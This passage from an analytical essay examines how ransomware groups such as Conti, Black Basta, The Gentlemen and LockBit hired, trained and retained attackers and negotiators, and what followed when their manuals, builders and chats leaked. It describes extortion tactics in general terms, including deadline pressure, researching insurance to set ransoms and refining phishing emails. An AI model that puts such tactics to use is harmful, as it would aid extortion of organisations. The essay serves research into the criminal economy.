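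Whelan, Jones and colleagues, whose 2025 study Patrick describes, could identify the jobs of 104 of about 450 people. The leader had three senior managers, for human resources, operations and programming, and four middle managers. Six people handled recruitment and another six did administration, including paying invoices and resetting passwords. The study found only two negotiators and one intelligence analyst. These are minimum numbers, since the budget lists four intelligence staff and Check Point Research mentions two whole offices for people who spoke to victims. Even so, Conti evidently put a lot of effort into finding and looking after staff.

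Manatova and colleagues (2026) grouped messages into conversations and used them to study how well the organisation could withstand disruption. An earlier conference talk, *Relationships Matter* (2024), describes the approach. Manatova, a native Russian speaker, read the conversations to identify roles and relationships, and found a hierarchy based on mentorship and friendship as well as workflow. Tacit skill would pass from one member to another through mentorship, which a chart of who reported to whom would not show.

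Sadewo, Bright and colleagues, in *Managing Conti*, asked whether managers stayed central as time went on. They cleaned the logs down to 95,134 messages among 287 accounts, and classed nine accounts as upper management, nine as middle management and 81 as staff. The remaining 188 were affiliates or had no clear role. They then fitted a relational event model, which estimates how likely one account is to write to another at a given moment. In its usual form the rate for account i writing to account j is

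λᵢⱼ(t) = λ₀(t) · exp(β · xᵢⱼ(t))

where λ₀ is a baseline rate, x describes the pair (for instance, whether the sender is a middle manager) and β is how strongly each characteristic raises or lowers the rate. For each message somebody sent, the researchers compared that pair of accounts with a sample of pairs who could have written at that moment and did not. They let the effects differ between four periods.

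Conti's upper managers sent and received many messages at first, then withdrew from routine communication. When they did write, they still tended to contact people of other ranks. The middle managers stayed active in most periods. Conti could therefore run from day to day without much visible involvement from its upper managers, but it still needed its middle managers.

This seems to contradict Whelan and colleagues, who found that the leader communicated more with coders and testers than with his senior managers. The difference may come from timing. According to Cornell and colleagues' figures, about 41% of the messages in the archive were sent in the first 88 days, in the summer of 2020. A count over the whole twenty months is therefore weighted heavily towards that summer, when the leaders were still writing to everybody.

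On 17 September 2020, near the end of this busy period, someone asked 64 members for people with experience managing projects and programming teams. Cornell and colleagues mention the request only to date a change in the network, but it is some of the most direct evidence of a shortage at Conti, which had programmers and was looking for someone to manage them.

Supervision also took effort. KrebsOnSecurity describes an upper manager who, in August 2021, told a subordinate to make quiet weekly checks that the network administrators were not undermining the group. A legal company can rely on contracts and the courts for some of this supervision.

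Phipps and Nurse used more than 500 sources to compare Conti with two other large ransomware services, LockBit and BlackCat. They found strong leadership and business-like operations in all three. They chose these groups for their prominence, so the comparison can't show whether a small group needs the same structure.

### One administrator at The Gentlemen

The Gentlemen divided their work among far fewer people than Conti did. Nine accounts appear in the exported chats, and the administrator's account sent 1,891 of the 3,366 messages, or 56%. (Ransom-ISAC's counts for the nine accounts add up to 3,733, so it probably counted some messages twice, and the true share may be closer to half.) The administrator was in 18 of the 22 rooms. He chose targets, handed out tools and connection settings, drafted ransom notes and made the strategic decisions, work that would have been spread across several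 departments at Conti. Another member broke into networks, handled payments and developed the software the group used to control victims' machines.

The administrator may have had a combination of skills that nobody else in the group had. He may also have kept the work to himself because he didn't trust the others. He had already written in February 2026 about what to do if there were "rats" on board again. He seems to have been short of time, since his messages span about fifteen hours of the day and the group wrote most on Sundays.

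The archive probably understates how many people did the work. One member mentioned that his own people were improving tools for him, and they don't seem to have accounts in the exported rooms. Affiliates outside these chats also did some of the work. The choice of rooms may also make the administrator look busier than he was relative to everyone else.

Still, the monitoring service RansomLook attributes more than 400 publicly claimed victims to The Gentlemen in about ten months. Check Point Research attributes at least 700 to Conti from its emergence in 2020 to March 2022. The counts are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a ransomware service can attack on a large scale without employing as many people as Conti did. Conti probably needed much of its management because it had so many employees. If AI agents replaced some of the staff, a group would need fewer managers to chase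 reports and pay wages.

### Skills outside the computer

Choosing a victim and setting a price takes research. Gray and colleagues found a Conti team that attacked only defence companies, which suggests that members divided targets by industry. The Gentlemen looked up victims' revenue in ZoomInfo, a commercial database. Black Basta studied a company's contracts, finances, backups and insurance before settling on a demand, according to CyberScoop's *How ransomware syndicates weaponize corporate-style organization*, an opinion article by an executive of the security firm Intel 471. Insurance policies are especially useful because they indicate what the victim can pay. Most of this work is reading that a careful person could learn to do from a checklist.

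Judging which victims will bring trouble is harder. In one exchange, a Conti attacker defended choosing a sports treatment centre by pointing out that it had insurance and no resuscitation unit. A senior developer told him to leave it alone because the group had a rule against attacking healthcare. Conti attacked Ireland's health service anyway, so poor discipline may have mattered more than poor judgement.

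Negotiators had to judge how frightened the victim was. According to CyberScoop, negotiations could take up to two weeks, and the attackers might set a tight deadline and extend it if payment seemed likely, or cut it from days to hours to cause panic. In the Silent Ransom Group archive, Martin found a negotiation in which somebody mocked a $100,000 offer as "missing a zero". In later entries the figure rises to $500,000, then $3 million, and finally a contract for $6 million. If the group's own records are accurate, holding out raised the price sixtyfold. Knowing when to hold out is hard to teach in a manual because it depends on how a particular law firm is reacting that week.

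Telephone deception also takes tacit skill, since a caller has to sound convincing and recover when an employee becomes suspicious, but this skill may not have been scarce. Black Basta's call team worked a fixed shift from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. Moscow time, roughly office hours on the American east coast, and the group also hired outside phone operators as contractors. Many people have presumably learned to be persuasive on the phone in sales or customer support, so a group that can hire them needs only to find enough who speak the victim's language and are willing to do the work.

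Silent Ransom Group had more trouble with the people it sent into offices. One law firm told the group it knew that somebody had entered its New York office and copied files onto a flash drive. The task requires little technical ability, but the group's apparent leader estimated in February 2026 that only one recruit in ten was usable. Some took the money and disappeared, while others lost their nerve at the entrance. The group sent some recruits on paid test assignments, and its leaders discussed tracking them in case they stole from the group or went to the FBI. These problems were mostly about nerve and trust, so better instructions would not have solved them. *The cybercrime industry* treats trust as the industry's central puzzle, since coders, managers and street criminals have built it together despite having every reason to distrust one another.

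### Where experience was hardest to replace

This leaves the attackers and negotiators, who could not rehearse on the real victim, as the likeliest holders of scarce tacit skill.

Conti seems to have had too few competent attackers. Check Point Research found that they were on call even over New Year, when other employees in practice had a paid holiday, and that they celebrated getting an ordinary weekend off. This was partly because a break-in can fail if nobody is there to continue it. But Conti could hire programmers by the dozen, and with enough competent attackers it could have organised shifts. When it recruited openly on a criminal forum in late 2021, it asked for "top networkers" who could already deal with companies' defences, so it apparently preferred hiring experienced attackers to training new ones.

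The evidence about negotiators is more mixed. Vectra AI reports that the same pseudonym appears as a negotiator in three groups over four years, based partly on Ransom-ISAC's judgement that one person was behind it, though several people could have used the name. A group might rehire such a person for rare ability, or because it already trusted him to deal with its victims and its money. Conti paid its negotiating staff no more than 1% of a ransom, even though a good negotiator could increase the ransom by millions. Irreplaceable negotiators could probably have demanded more.

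## Hiring, training and turnover

Conti's attackers and negotiators seem to have been harder to replace than its programmers. If that was because their skill was tacit, newcomers to those roles should have needed long practice or an experienced colleague before becoming useful. The Conti chats show fairly well how the group hired and briefed people for its ordinary jobs, but much less about how anyone learned to attack a network. The best evidence on that comes from Black Basta.

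### Getting hired at Conti

The chats cover different stages of hiring for different people, so the recruit described here is a composite. Suppose a Russian programmer had put his CV on headhunter.ru, a legitimate job site. He would not have seen a Conti advertisement there, because the group's leader had forbidden developer vacancies on such sites. Instead, Conti's human resources staff had bought software that gave them access to the site's CVs without its permission, and they emailed candidates directly. Check Point Research found that the staff complained of being swamped with unsuitable candidates, a problem made worse because they could not use the site's search filters.

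Human resources removed the programmer's name from the CV before sending it to a technical manager, though staff sometimes forgot. The manager and the candidate then communicated through human resources, so that the manager would not learn who the candidate was. At interview, the programmer might hear a cover story. One manager told a candidate that the company's main business was "software for pentesters", or security testers, which was plausible because security testers and cybercriminals use many of the same tools. If the interview went well, senior management decided what to offer.

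People who came through criminal forums knew what they were joining. Conti sent applicants for system administrator jobs to a chat account that handled the tests, and gave those who passed a permanent account. Its human resources staff also looked for attackers and administrators by taking contact details from a forum thread where a rival group, REvil, had advertised for staff after depositing a million dollars in bitcoin. One man who had worked on a red team, which tests an organisation's defences by attacking them, broke into Conti's chat server to speak to the leader, and later got a job.

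Conti therefore looked for programmers mainly on the ordinary labour market and for attackers mainly in the criminal underground. This fits with attackers needing experience that few legal employers provide. But the need for secrecy would have produced much the same split, because a manager can hide a program's purpose from the person writing it but can hardly hide the crime from someone asked to break into a hospital's network.

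The leader also set up a referral scheme for coders. An employee who brought one in received a bonus equal to the newcomer's second salary if the newcomer lasted more than a month. The condition suggests that early departures were common enough to worry the leader.

### What newcomers learned from instructions and from people

Training for some jobs was a short conversation. Krebs on Security (2022) quotes a technical lead telling a new tester that "our work is generally not difficult, but monotonous". The tester was to run files, check them by a set procedure, report any faults to the person responsible and pass on the finished version, repeating the checks every few hours during an eight-hour shift. The lead added that "career advancement is possible". The recruit replied that he had started at Conti as a code tester a year earlier, so he needed less explanation than a beginner. Even so,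 nearly everything in the briefing was codified knowledge that a patient newcomer could probably have followed.

Managers also gave negotiators rules. According to Dark Reading's *What the Conti Ransomware Group Data Leak Tells Us*, they told them to "be nice" when a payment in the millions was possible, and never to negotiate with lawyers, because lawyers would always pay in full. These resemble the rules that Dreyfus's novice follows, since a negotiator can apply them without judging the particular victim, but they don't help when a lawyer refuses to pay. Conti's attackers also had a manual, and Rapid7's *Conti Ransomware Group Internal Chats Leaked Over Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) mentions that it had leaked before the chats did.

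The chats contain plenty of supervision, but most of what Check Point Research describes is checking up on people. The leader messaged everyone to ask what they were working on, and middle managers demanded reports. Most of the reports went through encrypted or private channels and are lost. Year-end reviews came closer to teaching, as some team leaders told employees what they had done well, how they could improve and which training courses might help. Manatova and colleagues found that mentorship was one of the ties between members, which also suggests teaching, though the finding does not show what the mentors taught.

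Much of the rest may have happened in the offices. In 2020 these mainly housed attackers, negotiators and testers, and one senior manager was responsible for both the offices and staff training. This doesn't show that Conti put attackers and negotiators together because they had to learn by watching one another. Testers worked there too, although their own lead called testing easy, and an office also lets a manager see who is working.

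### Burnout and replacement

Dark Reading describes how recruits who did well could be promoted to more prestigious offices, the most sought-after being in Dubai, where employees got bigger cases and payouts. Krebs on Security found employees complaining that they had worked for days without a break while managers ignored their requests for time off. Low-level staff, most of them on $1,000 to $2,000 a month, burned out and left at a high rate, so the group was constantly recruiting. Rival groups were also approaching some of its best people.

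A manager counted 62 employees on 18 July 2021 and 87 salaried employees on 30 July, an increase of 25 in twelve days if he counted the same way both times. In May the leader had asked for 100 more "encoders", most of them for the teams that attacked networks. "Encoders" is probably a machine translation of the Russian for "coders", so he may have wanted programmers to support the attackers. If he meant attackers, the request would suggest that they were not hard to find. In either case, the July figures suggest that he did not get 100 new employees.

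None of this evidence gives a turnover rate. Krebs on Security judged turnover "quite high" from reading the chats, and some departures had nothing to do with burnout or ability. Conti several times dismissed many employees at once as a precaution after a security breach.

Conti did try to keep its staff. In *Ransomware HR*, Martin, Whelan and Bright (2025) studied its personnel practices in tens of thousands of messages, using organisational support theory. The theory holds that employees are more committed and work harder when they believe their employer values their work and cares about their welfare. They found that Conti used a variety of practices to make workers more satisfied and committed, many of them supported by research on the theory. The reviews and the training advice look like practices of this kind.

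Sound practices did not necessarily keep people at Conti, because its managers also fined staff and refused them time off, which on the same theory should have driven them away. The theory explains whether people want to stay, not whether they can do the work. If most of the people who left Conti were tired and badly paid, their leaving is little evidence of how hard the job was to learn.

Conti's leader said that deceived programmers stayed because, by the time they understood what they were building, they had put in many hours and nothing bad had happened to them. In his account, they stopped worrying about the consequences, which left only a moral objection that a pay rise usually settled. He claimed that this worked well but gave no figures, and he would have heard less from programmers who stopped replying.

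### Were the jobs easy to teach?

Conti kept up its attacks while constantly replacing staff. This may mean that many of its roles were easy to teach, since otherwise the work would have stopped each time somebody left. The tester's briefing and the speed of hiring in July 2021 support this interpretation.

This reading may not hold for the whole group, for two reasons. First, much of the turnover may have been among the quieter accounts in Cornell and colleagues' study, while a fairly steady core did most of the work. Second, a job that is hard to teach can still be easy to fill. Conti hired reverse engineers whom universities and other employers had presumably already trained, so their skill could be largely tacit without holding the group back.

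The constant supervision is weaker evidence than it seems for the opposite reading, that the work required judgement that was hard to pass on. Managers might have kept asking, correcting and reviewing because written instructions were not enough, but managers also supervise for other reasons. *Decomposing Culture within Threat Actor Groups*, which analysed Conti's messages using standard scales of national and organisational culture, found high "power distance", meaning that members accepted large inequalities of power. In a group like that, bosses may give orders and demand reports whether or not anyone needs help. Conti's managers also had to keep track of anonymous strangers, most of them working remotely, who might be idle or stealing.

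Supervision is evidence of tacit skill only when the supervisor changes how somebody does the work. Much of the supervision at Conti seems to have consisted of managers checking on progress, such as asking whether a server was ready, which teaches nothing. The testers' work and much of the routine administration were therefore probably easy to teach. The Conti chats are inconclusive about whether the attackers' work was too.

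### The second office at Black Basta

Black Basta had two offices in Moscow. *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks* (Tologonov and Fokker, 2025) reports that office workers needed permission to leave. *Behind Black Basta* (Yoshikawa, Kasuya and colleagues, 2025) concludes that members both lived and worked at the group's bases, and reproduces long discussions of the canteen menu and of who had let the food in the fridge go off. A beginner there was close to experienced members for most of the day.

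It did not always help. On 20 November 2023 the group's leader sent a furious message to the man in charge of the second office. The group had obtained logins to several companies' networks over the weekend, and the second office had failed to complete the attack on one of them, an Australian meat producer. The leader said this was because they had "no knowledge and no experience" of working from that kind of access. He had sat down with them and got part of the attack working himself. A different victim, reached through the same kind of access, had paid that same day.

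The leader wrote that learning the work meant going through "a life-long journey", and that without it the team were "like blind kittens". He blamed the head of the office, whose staff wanted to develop but were learning nothing new from him. If the head would not teach them, the leader would rather close the office.

This is better evidence of tacit skill than anything in the Conti hiring records. The second office had the access, and presumably the same software as everyone else, but still could not do the job. The leader responded by sitting beside them and then demanding a better teacher, and did not propose hiring more people or writing a guide.

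The exchange is still not proof, because the leader complained of missing knowledge as well as missing experience, and good notes might have supplied some of the knowledge. The exchange also does not show whether the same people later succeeded after coaching.

The head of the office also gave a different explanation. In a reply less than forty minutes later, he wrote that his people were tired of sitting around while one person did everything, "on standby hoping to catch something". He added that they had worked extremely hard before and seen no profit, that there was not enough money to go round, and that relations with the other office were bad. He was defending himself and may have exaggerated. But if he was right about the waiting, it would also explain the second office's lack of experience, because its people were getting little practice.

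At the time, the leader was moving the group from mass emails to bought or stolen logins, and said he would send no more spam. People who had been competent at the old routine became beginners again. Yoshikawa and colleagues interpret the exchange as a sign that the leader thought constant learning was necessary for survival. If so, some of a ransomware group's tacit skill goes out of date, and the group has to keep replacing it even when nobody leaves.

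The group did write some things down. Tologonov and Fokker describe a technical manual that one programmer wrote and shared with the team. It explains what Black Basta's own software for controlling victims' machines can do, but an attacker would still have to decide what to do with that software on an unfamiliar network. That judgment is closer to what the second office seems to have lacked.

Black Basta also had difficulty replacing one programmer, which suggests that not all programmers were interchangeable. The group had relied on a program called Qakbot to get into networks until police disrupted it in August 2023. In April 2024 the leader said that a substitute had taken a year to develop because its author was less skilled than Qakbot's. Only about eight months had passed since the takedown, so either the year was approximate or work had begun earlier. The leader still valued the weaker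 programmer enough to invite him to move to Russia, offering money, help with documents and housing, and eventually a place in the office. Someone who could build this kind of program well was evidently much harder to find than an ordinary coder.

### Hiring experience instead of teaching it

A group can avoid most of the training problem by recruiting people who already know the work. The Gentlemen tried this from the start. StealthMole's *From RAMP to Ransom* (2025) describes an advertisement for affiliates that appeared on a criminal forum in English, Russian and Chinese on 12 September 2025, three days after the group's first post on its leak site.

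The Gentlemen offered affiliates 90% of each ransom instead of the usual 80%, which halved the group's own share. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes Check Point's view that this attracted "experienced operators from competing programs". An update to the same article adds that, according to the security firm Prodaft, the administrator also gave affiliates access to victims' networks, which would appeal to those who had skill but no access. The larger share does little for a beginner who cannot obtain a ransom.

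The leaked chats contain some evidence of teaching. Ransom-ISAC found a screenshot of an internal training guide to one networking technique, and in April 2026 a member posted installation instructions for a tool. The chats also show one member's progress. He joined the chat server on 17 November 2025 and first spoke to a more active attacker on 3 December. By 15 January, 59 days after he joined, the two were inside a telecommunications company's network. That would be fast for a novice, but the dates don't show how much he knew when he arrived. He may already have been a member of the group, which had moved to that server only a few days before he joined it.

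Krebs on Security traced one of the administrator's earlier handles to a several-month course on common security-testing tools that he joined in June 2020. His posts there show him struggling to use the tools. He had the software and a course to explain it, so his difficulty is what one would expect if the skill was partly tacit. Five years later he was running a group that became the second most active in the world by number of victims.

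This is also the closest any of the archives comes to showing the same person fail and later succeed, but there is no record of the five years in between. He may have improved through practice, found better colleagues, or moved into work that suited him. Most people struggle at the beginning of a course, including those who need only a few more weeks. The evidence that the beginner and the administrator are the same person also depends on matching accounts, although Prodaft told Krebs on Security that it had reached the same conclusion with high confidence.

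### The case of "Tinker"

Many experienced people have moved between ransomware groups. Flare's *Deciphering Black Basta’s Infrastructure from the Chat Leak* reports that an entire Conti team founded Black Basta and stayed in control under the same leader. In private messages from late 2022 and early 2023, quoted by Computer Weekly, he said that he knew 90% of Conti. According to Security Affairs' *Leaked Black Basta chat logs reveal internal conflicts*, some of Black Basta's key members left in early 2025 for Cactus and other groups. Intel 471's *A look at ‘Tinker,’ Black Basta’s phishing fixer, negotiator* (2025) attributes Black Basta's income of more than $100 million partly to recruiting criminals who had already honed their skills elsewhere.

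A man using the handle Tinker negotiated with Black Basta's victims and managed its call centres. He told the group's leader that he had worked for one of Conti's managers and was also negotiating for BlackSuit, a Conti offshoot formerly called Royal. If this is true, Black Basta and BlackSuit each got an experienced negotiator without having to train him, and nobody had to write down what he knew.

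The evidence for Tinker's role at Conti is mostly his own word. Intel 471's *Black Basta exposed* says only that he "allegedly" had the same role there, and warns that leaked chats can be ambiguous and hard to verify. Tologonov and Fokker report one detail that can be checked. Tinker said he rewrote a pro-Russian statement that a colleague had posted on Conti's website in 2022, changing it to say that the group was for peace. Conti did soften its statement within hours, but the change was public, so anybody who had followed the news could have claimed credit for it.

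Tinker's connection with The Gentlemen is weaker still. Cardiet (2026), in *From Conti to The Gentlemen*, found his handle among the group's leaked files, in a log from the chat server Black Basta had used. Ransom-ISAC says the material from that server consists of screenshots, shared by members of The Gentlemen, of conversations from 2023, and no account called Tinker is among the nine in the exported rooms. The screenshots suggest that somebody in The Gentlemen had access to old Black Basta conversations, but they do not show that Tinker ever worked for The Gentlemen.

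Even three clear appearances of the name "Tinker" would be weak evidence that they were all the same person. Two people could choose such an ordinary word independently, and someone could also borrow or buy a known handle for its reputation. Silent Push's *What Recent Reporting Gets Right About The Gentlemen RaaS* tracks one affiliate through LockBit, Black Basta, Qilin and The Gentlemen over three years by an identifying mark in the affiliate's copy of a commercial attack tool. The mark is better evidence of movement than a name because it is harder to duplicate by accident. But copies of such tools change hands, so the mark may keep appearing after the affiliate has stopped using the software.

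If Tinker's account of himself is accurate, it also shows that suspicion can limit how freely experience moves between groups. He said he had lost touch with his old manager from Conti, who had come to believe that Tinker worked for the FSB, Russia's security service. Tinker denied it.

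## What happened when manuals and tools were leaked or sold

Tinker and others like him took their experience with them when they changed groups. Outsiders could get some of that experience without hiring anyone, because a Conti training manual, several ransomware programs and two groups' internal chats became public between 2021 and early 2025. Most of these leaks came before AI models were much use to attackers, so they are close to a natural experiment on whether beginners lacked only instructions and software. If that was all they lacked, many of them should have become successful attackers after the leaks. Many new group names appeared, but the few records of results suggest that getting paid stayed hard.

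### Conti's manual

On 5 August 2021 a former Conti affiliate posted the group's training documents on a Russian-language criminal forum. Conti normally used them to prepare new affiliates, according to Flashpoint's *Disgruntled Conti Affiliate Leaks Ransomware Training Documents*. The Record's *Disgruntled ransomware affiliate leaks the Conti gang's technical manuals* (2021) counts 37 text files, covering most of an attack, from exploring a victim's network to copying its data. The affiliate was angry that he had received only $1,500. ITPro's *Resentful hacker exposes Conti ransomware gang’s tools* quotes his complaint that the leaders "recruit suckers and divide the money among themselves".

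Researchers at the security firm Cisco Talos translated the manual into English. One of them, Azim Khodjibaev, argued in Dark Reading's *Translated Ransomware Playbook Gives Rare Insight into Gang's Operation* that Conti had made the manual so simple because it wanted relatively unskilled affiliates and relied on "quantity of participants". The leaker's pay fits this explanation, since an attacker could not bargain for more if Conti could replace them with anyone able to follow the manual.

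However, the manual's purpose doesn't show that it worked, and nobody has published a count of how many affiliates read it and then completed an attack. A few months after the leak, Conti was advertising for attackers who could already deal with companies' defences, so the manual had probably not produced enough of them.

The Record reported that security researchers would not call the leak's contents groundbreaking, because Conti and other groups had used the same basic methods for years. A determined beginner could presumably have found most of this material elsewhere. If the leak produced few new attackers, this could be because tacit skill was the barrier, or because the instructions had never been scarce.

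After Conti's chats became public in 2022, Silent Push's *Consequences* predicted that the chats would help would-be attackers more than defenders and would inevitably spread the problem. The chats included tips from senior to junior staff, which a formal manual might leave out. Testing the prediction would require finding people who read the chats and then carried out attacks, and no study has done this.

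### Free ransomware

Ransomware has leaked both as source code and as builders. Source code is the program as its developers wrote it, so a buyer or downloader needs some programming ability to change and compile it. A builder is a program with menus that produces finished ransomware for someone who cannot program. Cisco Talos lists Babuk, Conti and LockBit among the groups whose code or builders became public from 2021. LockBit's builder appeared on Twitter in September 2022, after the group's operator fell out with his developer, according to *Leaked LockBit 3.0 builder used by 'Bl00dy' ransomware gang in attacks* (Dissent, 2022).

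A leaked builder provides only part of what a ransomware service does. Security Affairs' *Leaked LockBit 3.0 ransomware builder used by multiple threat actors* describes a previously unknown group that used the builder soon after the leak. Its ransom note sent the victim to an email address and a chat account because the group had no access to LockBit's negotiation site.

In The Record's *A ransomware source code leak spawned at least 10 ‘Babuk’ imitators*, Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future says his team found more than 150 "new" ransomware groups in 2022, most of them using stolen code from Conti or another group, REvil. He says the team found another 88 "new" variants, mostly recycled, in the first four months of 2023.

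These figures count names and programs, and an experienced attacker can quickly adopt a new name. Established groups also used the leaked code, so it saved experts work as well as sparing beginners from learning to program. The security firm SentinelLabs found overlaps with Babuk's code in the programs Conti and REvil used to attack company servers. Conti had been having trouble getting its own program to work.

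The amounts attackers demanded are better evidence that some users were newcomers. Cisco Talos found that several new actors working from leaked code asked for between $3.50 and $4,390, while well-known groups typically asked for millions. Talos suggests they may have been working alone, testing their software, or new to the business. Some may have chosen victims who couldn't pay more, such as individuals and small firms. Others wanted something besides money. BushidoToken's *Lessons from the Conti Leaks* mentions activists who modified Conti's code to attack Russian organisations in retaliation for the invasion of Ukraine.

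### Bl00dy and DragonForce

The ransomware group Bl00dy began operating in May 2022 and apparently never developed its own tools, according to *A Pressing Matter Part I* (Price and Spiteri, 2025), a study by the security firm Cyjax. It used code from Babuk, Conti and LockBit, and was attacking companies with LockBit's builder about a week after the builder leaked.

WatchGuard's *Bl00dy*, an unfinished catalogue entry, lists 26 victims, nine of them in education. It gives ransom demands for four of them: $1,500, $2,000, $5,000 and $15,000. It is not known whether any victim paid. CISA (2023), the American cybersecurity agency, reports that in early May 2023 the FBI saw the group trying to break into education organisations through a flaw that attackers had first exploited only weeks earlier. Bl00dy's members could therefore keep an operation going for a year and adopt a new method quickly.

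It is also unclear whether Bl00dy's members were beginners. Price and Spiteri note that switching between groups' code can make attacks harder to detect, so a skilled attacker might choose to borrow software.

DragonForce, a ransomware service, probably also built its program with LockBit's leaked builder. In 2025 it was responsible for extortion attacks on the British retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods. Price and Spiteri attribute the break-ins to an affiliate, probably Scattered Spider, a group with its own reputation. Bl00dy, using much the same encryption software, asked one victim for $1,500. The software can't account for the difference in scale, but these two cases don't show how much of it came from skill and how much from access, partners or choice of victim.

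### The missing comparison group

The best way to measure the leaks' effect would be to compare similar would-be attackers with and without the leaked material. No such comparison exists, because the leaks reached everyone on the forums at once. The next best method is to compare the years before and after the leaks, but other things changed too. For instance, when Conti broke up in 2022, its experienced members went looking for new names to work under.

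A simple before-and-after comparison could be misleading, as the rise of attackers without a group shows. Coveware's *Ransomware actors pivot away from major brands in Q2 2024* (2024) reports that more than 10% of the firm's cases that quarter came from attackers with no group affiliation, a larger jump than it had ever seen. Coveware attributed this to attackers trying to hide who they were, although beginners using free builders would produce the same pattern. By early 2025 lone extortionists were among the main attackers in its cases, and Coveware's *The organizational structure of ransomware threat actor groups is evolving* (2025) describes how infighting, deception and lost profits had discredited the large ransomware services. Tech Edition's *Coveware by Veeam reports sharp rise in Q2 2025 ransomware attacks* calls the lone attackers of Q2 2025 "experienced extortionists".

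Coveware's cases probably underrepresent beginners, because a person whose home computer is locked for a $50 ransom is unlikely to hire a response firm. Among attacks on companies, though, free software may have helped experienced affiliates leave their ransomware services more than it helped newcomers start.

### How The Gentlemen studied Black Basta

When Black Basta's chats leaked in February 2025, other criminals could read how a successful group had worked. KELA found from The Gentlemen's own leaked chats that its members had shared screenshots of Black Basta's conversations, focusing on how the group had used email to get into companies.

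Chats can teach things that manuals leave out. In one leaked exchange, a Black Basta member rejects a stock email as unconvincing and asks for something more natural. The correction shows a reader what an experienced attacker noticed, which the writer of a manual might never think to record. In Collins's terms, the leak accidentally made some relational tacit knowledge explicit.

Readers of the leaked Black Basta chats still had to work out some details for themselves. Members of The Gentlemen debated whether Black Basta had sent its emails in bulk or from mailboxes it had already taken over inside companies, and they couldn't ask the people who had sent them. KELA also found that The Gentlemen experimented with stolen mailboxes, though nothing connects a particular successful attack to something a member had read in the chats.

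Ransom-ISAC judges The Gentlemen to be Black Basta's successor, so some members may have worked for Black Basta and been reviewing their own group's history. The debate about the emails suggests that at least the members asking had not helped send them. But all of them belonged to a working group with experienced attackers, so the episode shows that practitioners can learn from another group's records. A beginner reading the same chats alone would have had nobody to explain what the participants took for granted.

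### Buying skill

Someone who cannot learn a skill may be able to pay for it. Access brokers sell ways into networks, and much of what else an attacker needs is for sale on criminal forums. Price and Spiteri followed a forum user they call RedLotus, who claimed to have written a ransomware program and planned to sell a complete operation. Between April and June 2025 he hired another user to build a control panel, looked for a server to rent and advertised for an artist to draw a logo. The panel's developer then accused him of fraud and took the dispute to the forum's arbitration process. RedLotus could find specialists easily, but specialists have good reason to avoid a buyer who they doubt will pay them.

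Large groups buy expertise too. BushidoToken found that in June 2021 a Conti member relayed an offer of an exploit for an unpublished software flaw, priced at "60k". Cardiet mentions that Conti hired outside code reviewers.

Some services lend their affiliates skilled staff. Price and Spiteri describe an advertisement by a group called Medusa that offered support and negotiation teams along with its ransomware, so an affiliate there would not need to be a good negotiator. But they also note that newcomers without a reputation struggle to find a service that will take them. Newcomers can use a free builder instead, but then they have no support team.

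The split of ransoms roughly shows what ransomware services will pay for people who can carry out attacks. In 2021 core teams normally kept 20% to 30% of a ransom, according to Tech Newsday's *Angry Conti Ransomware Affiliate Leaks Gang Information* (2021). LockBit kept 20%, and The Gentlemen advertised a 10% cut, leaving affiliates 90%. KELA found that The Gentlemen's administrator described the same cut in private, so the offer seems to have been real.

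The higher share suggests that capable affiliates were still expensive after ransomware itself had become cheap. But it is not a clean measure of skill, because affiliates were also wary after services had cheated them for years. The Gentlemen let them run their own negotiations and receive the ransom in their own wallets, which helped protect them from being cheated by the group itself.

### LockBit's $777 programme

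LockBit traditionally asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. After police disrupted the group in February 2024, it opened what Searchlight Cyber calls a lower tier, with an entry fee of $777. The database stolen in 2025 comes from this tier. Researchers could find only some of the payments, so some members may not have paid.

*From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, followed the 75 accounts from registration to ransom. Half of the accounts that created any ransomware did so within about seven hours of joining. Britain's National Crime Agency had earlier published similar figures for LockBit's original programme in *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*.

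| Stage reached | Original programme, to February 2024 | $777 programme, December 2024 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Joined | 194 | 75 |
| Created ransomware for an attack | 148 (76%) | 54 (72%) |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 (61%) | 35 (47%) |
| Received a ransom | 80 (41%) | 10 (13%) |
| Source | National Crime Agency | Gray and colleagues |

About three-quarters of the members of each programme made the ransomware, which took little skill. The programmes differ much more in how many members got paid. Gray and colleagues attribute this to the police operation, which damaged LockBit's reputation and drove its better affiliates away. That is plausible, but the records for the cheaper programme cover little more than four months, so its members also had less time to earn anything.

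The study's headline comparison, a fall in the "compromise-to-payment" rate from 54% to 11.5%, exaggerates the decline. The first figure divides the 80 affiliates who received money by the 148 who had created ransomware. The second divides 18 paying victims by 156 copies of the software. An affiliate with one paying victim and nine who refused would have a 100% success rate in the first calculation and 10% in the second. The fall from 41% to 13% in the table is a fairer comparison.

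Gray and colleagues also infer a "talent pool bottleneck" because only 156 of 1,183 copies of the ransomware led to a compromised victim. But many of the other 1,027 were not failed break-ins, because affiliates often made several copies for one victim and some copies were tests. The National Crime Agency's figures include one affiliate who built 127 attacks, negotiated 50 times and received several ransoms.

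Even among affiliates who got paid, income was very uneven. Eighteen victims paid $2.46 million in total, 86% of it in a single payment of about $2.1 million. The other 17 victims paid roughly $20,000 each on average. The researchers inferred the largest payment from LockBit's commission, because the chat breaks off on the day the database ends. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware* likewise found that many demands were below $20,000 and that only two or three affiliates were doing really well.

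Castaño and colleagues studied how these affiliates negotiated. They used a language model to compare the meanings of attackers' messages, sorted the messages into 24 groups, and counted how often one kind of message followed another. When they kept only the most likely 15% of these transitions, nine themes remained, including haggling over price, free test decryptions and threats to publish data. They call the result a playbook and think affiliates may have received training or written guidance.

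LockBit's software could have produced much of this pattern. Every chat opened with a ready-made message, and only the administrator could decrypt files, so each affiliate had to collect test files and then ask the victim to wait. The groups of messages also overlapped heavily, scoring about 0.12 on a scale where 1 means complete separation. The analysis also left out the rarer transitions, including the improvised moves that might distinguish an experienced negotiator from a beginner.

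The chats do contain some of these moves. Affiliates quoted victims' insurance policies and bank balances to argue that the victims could afford to pay. One affiliate said he had come to LockBit from another group, and another had brought a victim's stolen data from a rival service, so not everyone in the cheap programme was a beginner. Of the 81 victims who negotiated, 63 did not pay.

### The baseline without AI

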